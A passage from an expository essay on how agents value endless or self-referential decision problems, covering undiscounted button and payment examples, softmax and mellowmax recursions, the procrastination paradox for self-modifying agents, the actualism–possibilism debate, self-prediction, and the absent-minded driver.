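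Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in their 1965 book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*, split optimality into two conditions. A thrifty gambler never makes a move that lowers the value still attainable. An equalizing gambler doesn't leave value uncollected for ever. Write $V^*$ for the correct value. For a thrifty agent that starts in $s_0$ and is in $s_n$ after $n$ steps,

$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}[\text{utility collected in } n \text{ steps}] + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)]$$

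The left side is the best possible total. The agent therefore gets that total if the last term shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, and otherwise falls short by whatever remains of that term.

| | Button | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of the optimality equation | every V ≥ 1 | every V ≥ −1 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0 |
| Mistaken choice function | always wait | always pay |
| Its total | 0 | −1 |
| Is it thrifty? | yes | no |
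| Is it equalizing? | no | yes |
| Does its own total solve the equation? | no, since max(1, 0) = 1 | yes, since max(−1, −1) = −1 |

If the agent never presses, the attainable value stays at 1 at every step, but the agent never collects it. The agent that pays has nothing left to collect afterward, so it leaves nothing uncollected, but it chose a value of −1 when it could have had 0.

The table also shows how to check a proposed choice function in each kind of problem. In a negative problem, it is enough to check that every action is best when the later states have their correct values, because the uncollected value shrinks to 0. This is not enough in a positive problem, since waiting for ever at the button would pass the check. Blackwell proved that in a positive problem it is enough to compute the choice function's own total and check that it solves the optimality equation. In a negative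 problem, however, always paying would pass this check. A single check for both kinds of problem therefore requires knowing the correct values and making sure that the agent collects them.

Bertsekas addresses the same difficulty by considering policies that end. He calls a policy proper if it reaches the terminal state within a finite expected number of steps. A problem with costs then has two natural optima, the lowest cost over all policies and the lowest cost over proper ones. In the payment example these are 0 and 1, and both solve the optimality equation, as does every number in between. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the result of putting it into the right-hand side of the equation. The solution it finds depends on the guess. A guess of 0 stays at 0, a guess of 5 drops to 1, and a guess of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

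Another example from Bertsekas has no best proper policy. The agent may pay any amount from 0 to 1, and any payment above 0 ends the problem, so for every payment that ends it there is a smaller one that also does. Both optima are now 0, so the agent loses almost nothing by insisting on a policy that ends, but the only optimal policy is still to pay nothing for ever.

Engineers usually exclude such cases by assumption. The standard assumptions, set out in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022), are that at least one policy is sure to reach the goal and that any policy not sure to reach it has an infinite cost from some starting point. A positive minimum cost for every step guarantees the second condition. Bob's cost of 0.1 per block does this, since he would lose an infinite amount by walking around the city for ever. *Suboptimality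 Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* notes that an optimal policy exists and terminates under these assumptions. The button and payment problems don't meet these assumptions, because waiting costs nothing in either.

### What noise does to the payment problem

The softmax agent of the 2016 definition never faces several solutions to the undiscounted payment problem. It has a single solution, which is the wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent pays at any given step. The value of its situation satisfies

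$$V = p \times (-1) + (1 - p)\,V$$

At any finite α, however large, $p$ is above 0, so the equation gives $V = -1$, because an agent with a fixed positive chance of paying at every step eventually pays. Waiting is therefore also worth −1, so the two actions tie and softmax gives each a probability of ½. The agent pays after two steps on average, while the agent that maximises and values its situation correctly never pays.

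In the payment problem, softmax does not approach perfect maximisation as α goes to infinity. The limit of its value is −1, which solves the Bellman optimality equation but isn't the optimal agent's value. The earlier bound on the loss from noise, $m \log(n)/\alpha$ over $m$ choices, doesn't rule this out, because $m$ has no upper limit here. In the button problem, softmax also chooses each action half the time, but it gets the best possible total, 1, because it is sure to press the button eventually.

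The entropy bonus does even worse, because it changes the payment equation to $V = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(e^{-\alpha} + e^{\alpha V})$, which has no finite solution since the right-hand side is always larger than $V$. An agent that earns a bonus for every unpredictable choice can collect an unlimited amount by staying undecided.

A discount puts all this right for the maximiser, but not always for the softmax recursion. Asadi and Littman found a problem with two states, one of them terminal, and a discount γ of 0.98, in which the softmax recursion has two solutions for a range of values of α. When they ran SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, on the problem with α at 16.55, its estimates never settled. They attribute this to random updates that moved the estimates from one solution to the other. They knew of no earlier published example, although researchers had known since 1996 that the softmax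 average lacks the property that would rule one out.

That property requires an average to change by no more than the numbers that go into it. At α = 1, a softmax choice between 2 and 0 is worth 1.76, and one between 2.5 and 0 is worth 2.31. Raising one option by 0.5 raises the average by 0.55, because the agent also picks the better option more often. A discount of 2 per cent per step is too small to cancel the excess, so two different guesses about the later values need not get closer together as the computation proceeds.

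The payment problem shows how two solutions can each sustain themselves. With γ = 0.98 and α = 10, the equations

$$V = -p + 0.98\,(1-p)\,V, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(1 + 0.98V)}}$$

have three solutions:

| Value V | Probability of paying at each step |
|---|---|
| −0.97 | 0.37 |
| −0.72 | 0.05 |
| −0.002 | 0.00005 |

An agent that expects to pay soon sees little difference between paying now and waiting, so it often pays by mistake, and its expectation turns out to be correct. An agent that expects almost never to pay sees a difference of nearly 1 and rarely makes the mistake. Repeated substitution leads to one of these two solutions, depending on the starting guess, and moves away from a third solution that lies between them. The problem has three solutions for α between about 6.6 and 15, so in that range the discounted definition doesn't determine how the agent behaves, even when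 its utilities, its noise and the accuracy of its self-model are all fixed.

Asadi and Littman proved that their alternative, mellowmax, gives exactly one solution in any discounted problem. In this problem, with mellowmax's parameter also set to 10, the solution is −0.98. A computer using mellowmax will therefore find only this value, but it is close to the value for an agent that pays.

### The procrastination paradox

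Researchers who study machines that rewrite themselves encountered another form of the button problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox in a note from a December 2013 workshop. The agent in this paradox cares equally about every step, unlike an ordinary procrastinator, who gives too much weight to today's effort.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. If it does nothing now, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it needn't press it now. Its later selves all reason the same way, so the button never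 gets pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a default action, here pressing the button, and departs from it only when it finds a proof that another action is at least as good. To prove this about waiting, it has to assume that whatever its later self proves is true. Its later self uses the same rules of proof, and by theorems of Gödel and Löb, a consistent system of this strength can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. If the agent uses ordinary set theory, its argument for waiting therefore fails and it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes, such as replacing itself with a faster program that checks proofs by the same rules. They call this the Löbian obstacle, and warn that any way of avoiding it may bring the paradox back.

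One way around this problem is to use a sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one reliable. An agent with seven theories below its own can approve seven successors, each using the next theory down. In the button problem, it could put off pressing seven times, and then it would have to press. The sequence works like a finite lifetime, and Fallenstein and Soares find it unsatisfactory because the agent eventually runs out of theories.

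An endless sequence of theories, each proving the next one reliable, would avoid this. But Yudkowsky's note reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all the theories in such a sequence have only "nonstandard models". In these models, the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by extra ones that counting never reaches. Such a theory can include, without contradiction, the statement that the button gets pressed at some step, even though it never actually gets pressed.

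In reply, Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* proposed a weaker kind of trust. Theory number $n$ in the sequence is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that if $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then theory number $n + 1$ is consistent. For any particular $n$, the agent can check the condition mechanically, so each theory proves the next one consistent. Every theory in the sequence is also true of the ordinary numbers, provided that set theory is consistent.

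Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", such as Fallenstein's example that the world is never destroyed. If the world were going to be destroyed at some step, a long enough calculation could confirm it, so a consistent theory couldn't prove that it never would be. "The button gets pressed eventually" is different because no finite calculation can refute it. An agent of this kind can therefore trust its successors not to do harm, but that trust doesn't justify leaving the button for them to press.

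Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to extend the method to expected utility. If the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factors have a finite sum, everything after a given step can add at most a known amount, which shrinks as the step gets later. The agent can then rewrite "this plan is at least as good as that one" as a statement about every finite stretch of time, and it can trust its successors on statements of that form. They present this as a partial solution.

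The paradox also arises without formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system by Paul Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead and has almost the same problem. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives the paradox for agents that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions about the probable behavior of programs, including programs that use the oracle. Each agent must press unless it is certain that a later one will. The post shows that the oracle's answers are consistent exactly when they give probability 1, at every step, to a press at that step or later. They needn't give positive probability to a press at any particular step. Similarly, $V = 1$ solves $V = \max(1, V)$ whether or not anyone ever presses.

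A commenter on the post doubted that any of this deserves attention, since many methods of reasoning break down in infinite problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise. The reply was that people see at once that the button has to be pressed, so a theory that misses this fails to capture part of how they reason. The commenter has a point that problems like the button one are unlikely to arise, but an agent can have the same trouble without living forever. Backward induction has to start from a known last step, and agents making plans normally don't have one.

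### Testing the repairs

Economists and engineers have several ways to choose among endless plans without a permanent discount. It is useful to test each method on both the button and the payment, because a method that works for one may fail for the other.

| Repair | Button | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | presses, perhaps only at the last step | never pays |
| Average utility per step | indifferent | indifferent |
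| Overtaking, applied to whole plans | presses at some step | never pays |
| Discount tending to zero | presses at once | never pays |
| Small charge per step, tending to zero | presses at once | pays at once |
| Random tie-breaking | presses, after two steps on average | may pay or not, depending on the forecast |

A finite lifetime gives the right total in both problems. At the last step waiting is worth 0, so the agent presses the button if it hasn't already, and it doesn't make the payment. But it may not press until that step, so a longer life may mean a longer wait. The answer also depends on what happens at the end, because if the payment became compulsory at the last step, every earlier state would be worth −1, however distant the deadline.

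Average utility per step works well for the two endless jobs, which average 1 and 2, but it doesn't help here. A single gain or loss of 1 averages 0 over an endless future, so the agent has no reason to press or to avoid paying. A finer version breaks ties between plans with equal averages by comparing their totals, which brings back the original comparison.

Under the overtaking criterion, one plan beats another if its running total is ahead from some step onward. Pressing at any step overtakes never pressing, and never paying overtakes paying. The criterion can't rank some pairs of plans. For example, a plan that alternately gains 1 and loses 1 has a running total that switches between 1 and 0, so it is never permanently ahead of or behind a plan that gains ½ once. More importantly, the criterion gives the right answer about paying only if the agent compares whole plans. An agent that assumes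 it will pay tomorrow compares paying today with paying tomorrow, and the two running totals are equal from tomorrow on, so neither plan overtakes the other.

Letting the discount factor γ tend to 1 gives the right answer in both problems, even for an agent that chooses one step at a time. For every γ below 1, the agent presses immediately and never pays, so its behavior stays the same as γ approaches 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Bertsekas mentions solving a sequence of such discounted problems as a practical way to approximate an undiscounted one, since the discounted problems are easier to solve reliably.

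The method doesn't help when stopping at step $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$, because the best stopping step grows without bound as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9 the agent should stop at step 4, and at γ = 0.9999 at step 100 or 101, which are equally good. Noise also causes trouble. In the payment problem at α = 10, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.999 leaves only the solution near −1. The modeller therefore has to remove the noise before the discount, because the opposite order gives an agent that pays in the limit.

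Bertsekas adds a small cost δ to each step before the end, a seemingly similar remedy that gives the opposite answer to the payment problem. Never paying then has an infinite total cost, while paying at once costs 1 + δ, so the agent pays, however small δ is. He proves that as δ goes to 0, the optimal cost tends to that of the best proper policy, not to the lowest cost overall. Without discounting, an agent's impatience has to be included in its utilities, and here even slight impatience changes the optimal total from 0 to about −1. Whether that is a fault depends on the problem. If an unpaid demand causes a little worry every day for ever, the agent should pay.

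Random tie-breaking makes the agent press the button, because an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step will eventually act. In the payment problem, both forecasts remain consistent with what the agent does. If it expects that it will eventually pay, it sees a tie, tosses a coin, and eventually pays. If it expects never to pay, it sees no tie and never pays. A fixed rule is no better, because an agent that always breaks ties by ending the problem presses the button but also pays, while one that always breaks them by waiting never pays but also never presses.

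*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes an axiom, horizon continuity, that all these troublesome problems violate. It requires that if an agent follows one plan for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the utility of the combination approaches that of following the first plan forever as $n$ grows. At the button, waiting $n$ steps and then pressing is worth 1 for every $n$, but waiting forever is worth 0. For the payment, the corresponding values are −1 and 0. In both problems the utility jumps at infinity, and no single choice can make a difference there.

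Undiscounted problems that are sure to end satisfy horizon continuity. For problems that may never end, the paper derives a recursion that needs discounting in the long run, though the discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps. This is a better argument for discounting than convenience alone, because it starts from a condition on preferences, but that condition is open to dispute. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Anyone who answers no has preferences that jump at infinity, and so can't accept horizon continuity as a requirement of reason.

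Such a person can still handle the payment correctly by comparing never paying with every plan that ends in a payment. The agent in the 2016 definition cannot make that comparison, because it chooses only its present action and takes its forecast of all its later actions as given.

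## Deciding what the agent should assume about its later choices

An agent that takes its later choices as given needs a forecast of them. It can assume that it will choose the best available option at every later step, which gives the Bellman optimality equation. Or it can assume the choices it will actually make, good or bad, which amounts to policy evaluation with its true choice function.

These two self-models coincide if the later self can carry out the best action, knows enough to recognise it, has the same utilities as the present self and chooses without error. Such a self takes the best action, or one tied with it, because that is what it wants. If any of these conditions fails, the forecasts may differ. At the corner, Bob may not know that the café is still serving, or the smell of frying may give him a taste for donuts that he doesn't have now. If the café has closed, a meal there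 isn't available to him, and neither self-model should include it. Inability causes a problem when he counts an action as available that he will try, and fail, to carry out.

Different forecasts can lead to the same present decision. At α = 1, Bob values walking at 2.66 with a true forecast of his later choices and at 2.9 with an optimistic one, and both values are higher than that of the noodles.

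### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about the same gap since the 1970s, though they ask what an agent ought to do, not what an action is worth. Their standard case is best known from "Oughts, Options, and Actualism", a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined and someone else wrote it, and worst if he accepted and wrote nothing. He is able to write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. The question is whether he should accept.

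The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student needs comments on a paper. The student will get a first-rate job offer if the professor provides comments, a second-rate offer if someone else provides mediocre ones, and no offer if the professor promises comments but doesn't write them. If these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, the case has the same structure as the earlier choice between Stop and Go.

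Actualists compare what would happen if the professor accepted, which is worth 0, with what would happen if he declined, which is worth 6, and conclude that he should decline. Jackson and Pargetter value an option by "what would in fact be the case" if the agent took it, including whatever he would do afterwards. Possibilists hold that the agent ought to perform each act in the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. Here that series is to accept and then write, so they conclude that he should accept. In the recursion, an actualist uses the professor's true choice function in the average over later actions, while a possibilist replaces the average with a maximum.

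The two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do and still disagree about which of those things count as options. Smith distinguished two senses of ability. In the loose sense, the professor can produce the review if he can accept and, after accepting, can write it. In the strict sense, he can produce it only if wanting to now would result in his writing it later. If he will break any resolution he makes today, he has only the loose ability. Smith came to think that a moral principle should consider only what the agent can do in the strict sense, because agents "could not make practical use of" instructions to do anything else.

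Most of this literature concerns objective obligation, which depends on the facts whether or not the agent knows them, whereas expected utility depends on what the agent assumes. A professor who wrongly believes that he would write the review will calculate that he should accept, but an actualist will say that he is mistaken about his obligation. An agent therefore needs an accurate model of its own later choices to apply the actualist rule successfully.

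The literature also usually assumes that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism*, a more recent proposal, drops this assumption to accommodate those who think free choice requires an open future. The recursion does not need the assumption, because its forecast is a probability. As with Go, the professor should accept if the probability that he would write is above 0.6.

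### What each answer costs

Possibilism can recommend a first step that leads to disaster. Suppose that accepting and not writing has a value of −1,000 instead of 0. The professor still won't write, but possibilism recommends accepting anyway, because it assumes he'll take the better action later, and the maximum of 10 and −1,000 is 10. Making the outcome of not writing even worse wouldn't change the recommendation.

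Christopher Woodard gave a non-moral version of this objection. It would be best for a man named Smith to buy a plane ticket and fly, and he could do so, but he is afraid of flying and wouldn't board if he bought the ticket. Woodard found it hard to believe that this fact is irrelevant to whether Smith should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replied that boarding is within Smith's control in just the sense that keeping a promise is, so Smith ought to buy the ticket and board. This reply is consistent, but if Smith buys the ticket and doesn't board, the ticket is useless to him.

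Possibilists can give a more conciliatory answer by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. On their view, the professor ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. They can also agree that a friend who knows him well should tell him to decline, since Fred Feldman argued that good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, one should tell him to turn left. This may rescue the possibilist account of obligation, but it gives the professor little help with his reply to the invitation. If he knows himself as well as his friend does, he has to act on the conditional obligation.

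The main objection to actualism is that it excuses bad character. The professor seems to escape a duty merely because he is reliably lazy. The problem is worse in harsher cases. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. An actualist who compares what would happen has to say that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily refrain on both days.

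Actualists answer that ignoring how the agent would behave is worse, and possibilism can be lenient too. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who can spend this evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and can give money to charity tomorrow. Playing games and then giving is as good as any course open to him, so possibilism permits the games. But he will give if he reads and won't if he plays, so actualism requires him to read.

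The charge about character is serious against a theory of obligation, but much less serious against a way of computing expected utility. Accepting the invitation would in fact bring 0, even though the professor would be to blame for that. The possibilist figure is still worth computing, because the difference between it and the actualist figure shows how much the agent loses through its own later behavior. The professor gets 6 by declining and could have had 10, so he loses 4 by being unreliable, and 4 is also the most he should give up for anything that would cure it.

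Jackson and Pargetter held that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but they argued that he can still avoid doing wrong. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they imagine him accepting and writing. Then it would be false that he wouldn't write if he accepted, so the reason for declining would disappear. They separated the question of how to value options from the question of which set of options to compare, as *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also points out. Accepting is worse than declining when those are the options, but accepting and writing is the best of the complete courses of action.

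Their view requires them to give up the principle that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. The same pattern isn't odd in expected utilities, because a plan's total can exceed the expected utility of its first action whenever the agent won't carry out the rest. Here, accepting has an expected utility of 0, while the plan to accept and then write has a total of 10.

### Holding fixed only what the agent cannot now control

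Later views still consider what the agent will do, as actualism does, but more narrowly. Smith showed why with the example of Jones, who is driving through a tunnel behind a slow lorry. Her best option is to stay in lane and not accelerate. The second best is to change lanes and accelerate, and the third is to change lanes without accelerating. The worst is to accelerate without changing lanes, because she would hit the lorry. She is about to change lanes without accelerating.

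She will choose badly if she treats either half of her behavior as fixed when deciding on the other half. If she takes it as fixed that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and if she takes it as fixed that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she does both, she drives into the lorry. Smith concluded that an agent should compare complete descriptions of what it might do now, rather than hold fixed what it is freely doing at the moment.

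In a recursive definition, this lesson means that each action in a state should describe everything the agent does at that step, so Jones compares four actions instead of answering two separate questions. The forecast then applies only to later steps. A list of actions can also mislead by putting very different actions under one heading. Suppose that someone will commit a murder at home unless he either goes to work or stays in and gambles. If the list contains only "gambling" and "not gambling", the second heading covers both work and murder. Gambling then comes out ahead, because he would kill if he didn't gamble, even though going to work is better than gambling.

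The list can also include intentions. In another variation, the professor would accept only by deciding to make a false promise. But he could instead decide now to accept and write, and if he did, he would write. Smith's revised view tells him to accept because he can make that decision and it would be effective. A modeller can represent this with two ways of accepting, each leading to a state with its own probability that he writes.

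Douglas Portmore developed this idea and called it securitism. On his view, a course of action is an option only if the agent can secure it now, through permissible intentions and attitudes. Suppose that Doug could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by convincing himself at two that his life depended on it. That belief would be irrational, so at two he can't secure the healthy dinner in the required sense, and he has no obligation to eat it.

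Jacob Ross objected that securitism can make obligations change as time passes. In his example, kidnappers will corrupt Sally, a decent person, through no fault of hers. Nothing she can intend now will stop her from killing someone in five years, but she can now ensure that she kills one person and not two. When the time comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism implies that killing one person then is permissible as of now but forbidden when the time comes. Ross proposed that an agent should always do the best it can at that moment, holding fixed only what is not up to it then.

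A recursion can avoid Sally's problem if it separates forecasts from recommendations. When Sally values her present options, her choice function has to include the killing because she needs to know what will follow from them, but including it doesn't mean endorsing it. At the later step she makes a separate comparison, and the best action then is to kill nobody. The forecast and the recommendation would be conflated only if the modeller used a single rule for both.

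Other compromises involve several grades of obligation. Michael McKinsey held that an agent's primary obligation is to follow the best course open to it and that, if it won't, it has a secondary obligation to follow the next best, and so on down to the course just above the one it will actually take. So the professor who will accept and write nothing fails to meet two obligations, a primary one to accept and write and a secondary one to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on any of these views. But they disagree mainly about what to call an obligation. None of them denies that declining leads to a utility of 6 and accepting to 0, and the expected utility of the present action depends on those numbers.

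### Can an agent predict its own choices?

A true forecast requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, and several philosophers have denied that it can. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi defended a related thesis for decades under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, someone deciding between red and white wine can't rationally think there is a 70 per cent chance that they will choose red, although the waiter can.

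Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent choosing between acts doesn't need to know how likely it is to perform each one. It only needs to know what would result from each act and how much it likes the results. The recursion is consistent with this, because the formula for $EU_s[a]$ includes the probabilities of actions in the next state but not $C(a; s)$, the probability of the action being evaluated. The agent calculates that probability afterwards, from the expected utilities.

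In his reply to Spohn's argument, quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), James Joyce agrees that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always fallacious. But he thinks preventing the fallacy doesn't require Spohn's ban on probabilities for one's own choices, because they do no harm as long as they stay out of the calculation of expected utility. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that an agent could have a probability that is useless for a decision. Probabilities mainly record uncertainty, and people who are making up their minds are uncertain about what they will do.

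Spohn and Levi also argued from betting. The traditional way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is involves finding the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose that a diner prefers red wine to white by 2 units. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 12.5 if she orders white. She would gain 2.5, which outweighs her preference, so she takes the bet and orders white. A second bet costs 0.1 and pays 2. The odds are far better, but she would gain only 1.9, so she turns it down and orders red. Because her decisions depend on the gain and not the odds, they don't reveal any probability of her ordering white, and Spohn concluded that no such probability exists.

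Hájek replies that the bets fail to measure the agent's confidence because they change it. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because the prize might keep him awake. But he still had an opinion before the offer. The diner's behavior has the same explanation, since each bet gives her a new reason to order white.

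Levi's most distinctive argument is that the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out if a rational agent, certain that it will choose rationally, could assign probabilities to its options. Such an agent would give probability 0 to every option that isn't among the best. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so the inferior options would no longer be available.

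The argument has several weak points, and Hájek examines most of them. An agent can reasonably doubt its own rationality. Even if it has no such doubts, it may be sure that it will choose the best option without yet knowing which one that is, and it deliberates to find out. An agent can also be certain that it won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who has settled on the red wine could still order the white, and can still check that red was the better choice. This last objection seems the strongest, because Levi's conclusion relies on the assumption that an agent's available options depend on what it believes it might do.

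In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the betting argument and others, and found the case for the thesis unconvincing. He separated a weak version, in which a deliberating agent may not assign its options probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong one, in which it may not assign them any probabilities. Levi answered in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that even the weak version, as Rabinowicz had stated it, claimed too much, but he kept his own conclusion. More recently, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argued that much of the disagreement is about words. The thesis holds if having a probability means being disposed to bet in a certain way, but it fails under a trivial extension of that model.

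We can use the recursion without settling this dispute, because the recursion requires a forecast of later acts, not of the act under deliberation. Hájek notes that various defenders of the thesis explicitly allow an agent to have probabilities for its choices before it starts to deliberate about them. When the professor considers the invitation in March, he can estimate how likely he is to write a review in June by consulting his record, as a colleague would.

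Still, the two kinds of prediction are sometimes hard to separate. Hájek describes someone who is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday and is sure that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. If he can't have a probability for tonight's choice, he can't have one for next week's either, since the two must be equal. But an agent that chooses by the recursion needs neither probability. It only needs to know what it would choose next week if it had pizza tonight, and what it would choose if it had Chinese food. Those are conditional forecasts, and here both are certain. In general, $C(a'; s')$ doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to reach $s'$.

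Another objection is that an agent who predicts itself stops treating itself as an agent. Jennie Louise considers the argument that deliberating presupposes being able to act on reasons, while predicting presupposes being an object moved by causes outside one's control. Hájek replies that other people predict our choices without denying that we make them, often by imagining our reasons. The objection applies better to the professor. If he can't be bothered to write reviews, "I know I wouldn't do it" may be a decision that he is passing off as a forecast. Whether it is a forecast depends on whether he is able, in the strict sense, to get the review written by deciding today. If he is, he should list that decision among his present actions.

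In one case, the probability of the present act does affect that act's own expected utility. In the endless payment problem, waiting returns the agent to the same state, so the choice function has a single entry for paying now and paying later. A softmax agent's expectation of paying could therefore be self-fulfilling, and the reasoning looks much like the fallacy that Joyce condemned. A modeller can prevent this by adding the step number to the state, which gives paying now and paying later separate entries, but only if the agent can tell the steps apart.

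### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous neighbourhood, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

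Since he can't tell the junctions apart, his choice function has the same entry for both. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home when he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel when he continues twice, so his expected utility is

$$4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

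The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The driver should therefore continue two times in three, which gives him 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. (In ordinary problems, randomising never beats the best fixed choice. Piccione and Rubinstein show that it can do so only when an agent may come to the same point twice without knowing it.)

The trouble begins when he reaches a junction and thinks again. He always passes through the first junction and gets to the second in two trips out of three, so of all his arrivals at a junction, three in five are at the first. He should therefore give probability 0.6 to being there. Suppose he now imagines choosing a new probability p, which he will use here and at any junction still to come. His expected utility is

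$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p)$$

which is greatest at p = 1/3. He expects 1.8 from the new plan, against 1.6 from the old one, so he wants to change it. But he has learned nothing since he left the bar, as he knew all along that he would reach a junction, and his preferences are the same as before. If he followed the revised plan from the start, it would give him only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry denied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is any inconsistency. They argued that at either junction, the driver decides only what to do there. He can't change what he does at the other junction, so he should take that as given. He also knows that he uses the same reasoning at both.

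Let q be the probability of continuing that he assumes for the other junction. His chance of being at the first is then 1/(1 + q). If he continues from the first junction, he can expect 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second. With q = 2/3, continuing is worth

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$$

and exiting is worth

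$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$$

The two actions tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

| Assumed probability of continuing at the other junction | Chance of being at the first junction | Value of continuing here | Value of exiting here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

For any assumption below 2/3 he should certainly continue, and for any above it he should certainly exit. He can do what he assumes he does only at 2/3. This agrees with the plan because the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), where the numerator is the slope from the planning calculation and the denominator is the average number of junctions he reaches. The advantage at a junction is therefore zero exactly where the slope of the plan is zero.

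The driver expects 1.6 on the road but 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that before setting out he would accept an offer of 4/3 to call off the trip, even though he knew he would refuse the same offer as soon as he reached a junction. The figures differ because the one on the road is an average over arrivals at junctions. Trips that end at home or the motel count twice in that average, since he reaches two junctions on each of them. The bar's figure counts each trip once, and it is the right one for deciding whether to set out.

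Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, agreed that the paradox disappears if the driver controls only the junction where he is, but they saw no compelling reason to assume this. Their opponents had dismissed the idea of controlling a later junction as mysterious. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what "mysterious psychic process" convinces a driver that a change of mind at one junction is no evidence of a change of mind at the other, when the circumstances are identical. Suppose he takes his present choice to settle what he does here and at any later junction, while his beliefs about where he is still rest on the plan he has been following. Then the only plan he would not want to change on reconsideration is to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, this plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

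The main question is whether the driver should treat his choice at a later junction as something to predict or as something he is deciding now. Because he reasons similarly at both junctions, he has good evidence that he'll act the same way at both, but his present action doesn't cause the other one. The recursion evaluates one action while holding the forecast fixed, which fits the approach of Aumann, Hart and Perry. That gives a modeller a reason to adopt their approach, but it doesn't refute Piccione and Rubinstein, who said after reading all the replies that they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

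Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two agents, either of whom may come to a junction first. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. The optimal plan is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, but there is another in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This second equilibrium is worth 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home. A single driver can't follow it, because he would need to know which agent he was. Modeling later selves as separate people can therefore allow them more coordination than the person has.

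Even the approach of Aumann, Hart and Perry only tests plans, and bad plans can pass the test. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the best plan is never to exit, which gives 2. But a plan of always exiting also passes the test. When a driver with this plan reaches a junction, he knows it's the first, because he never gets to the second. If he continued, he would exit at the next junction and get 0, so he exits here and gets 1. His self-model is accurate, and exiting is his best action given that self-model. To get 2 he would have to change what he does at both junctions, which he can do when planning in the bar but not on the road.

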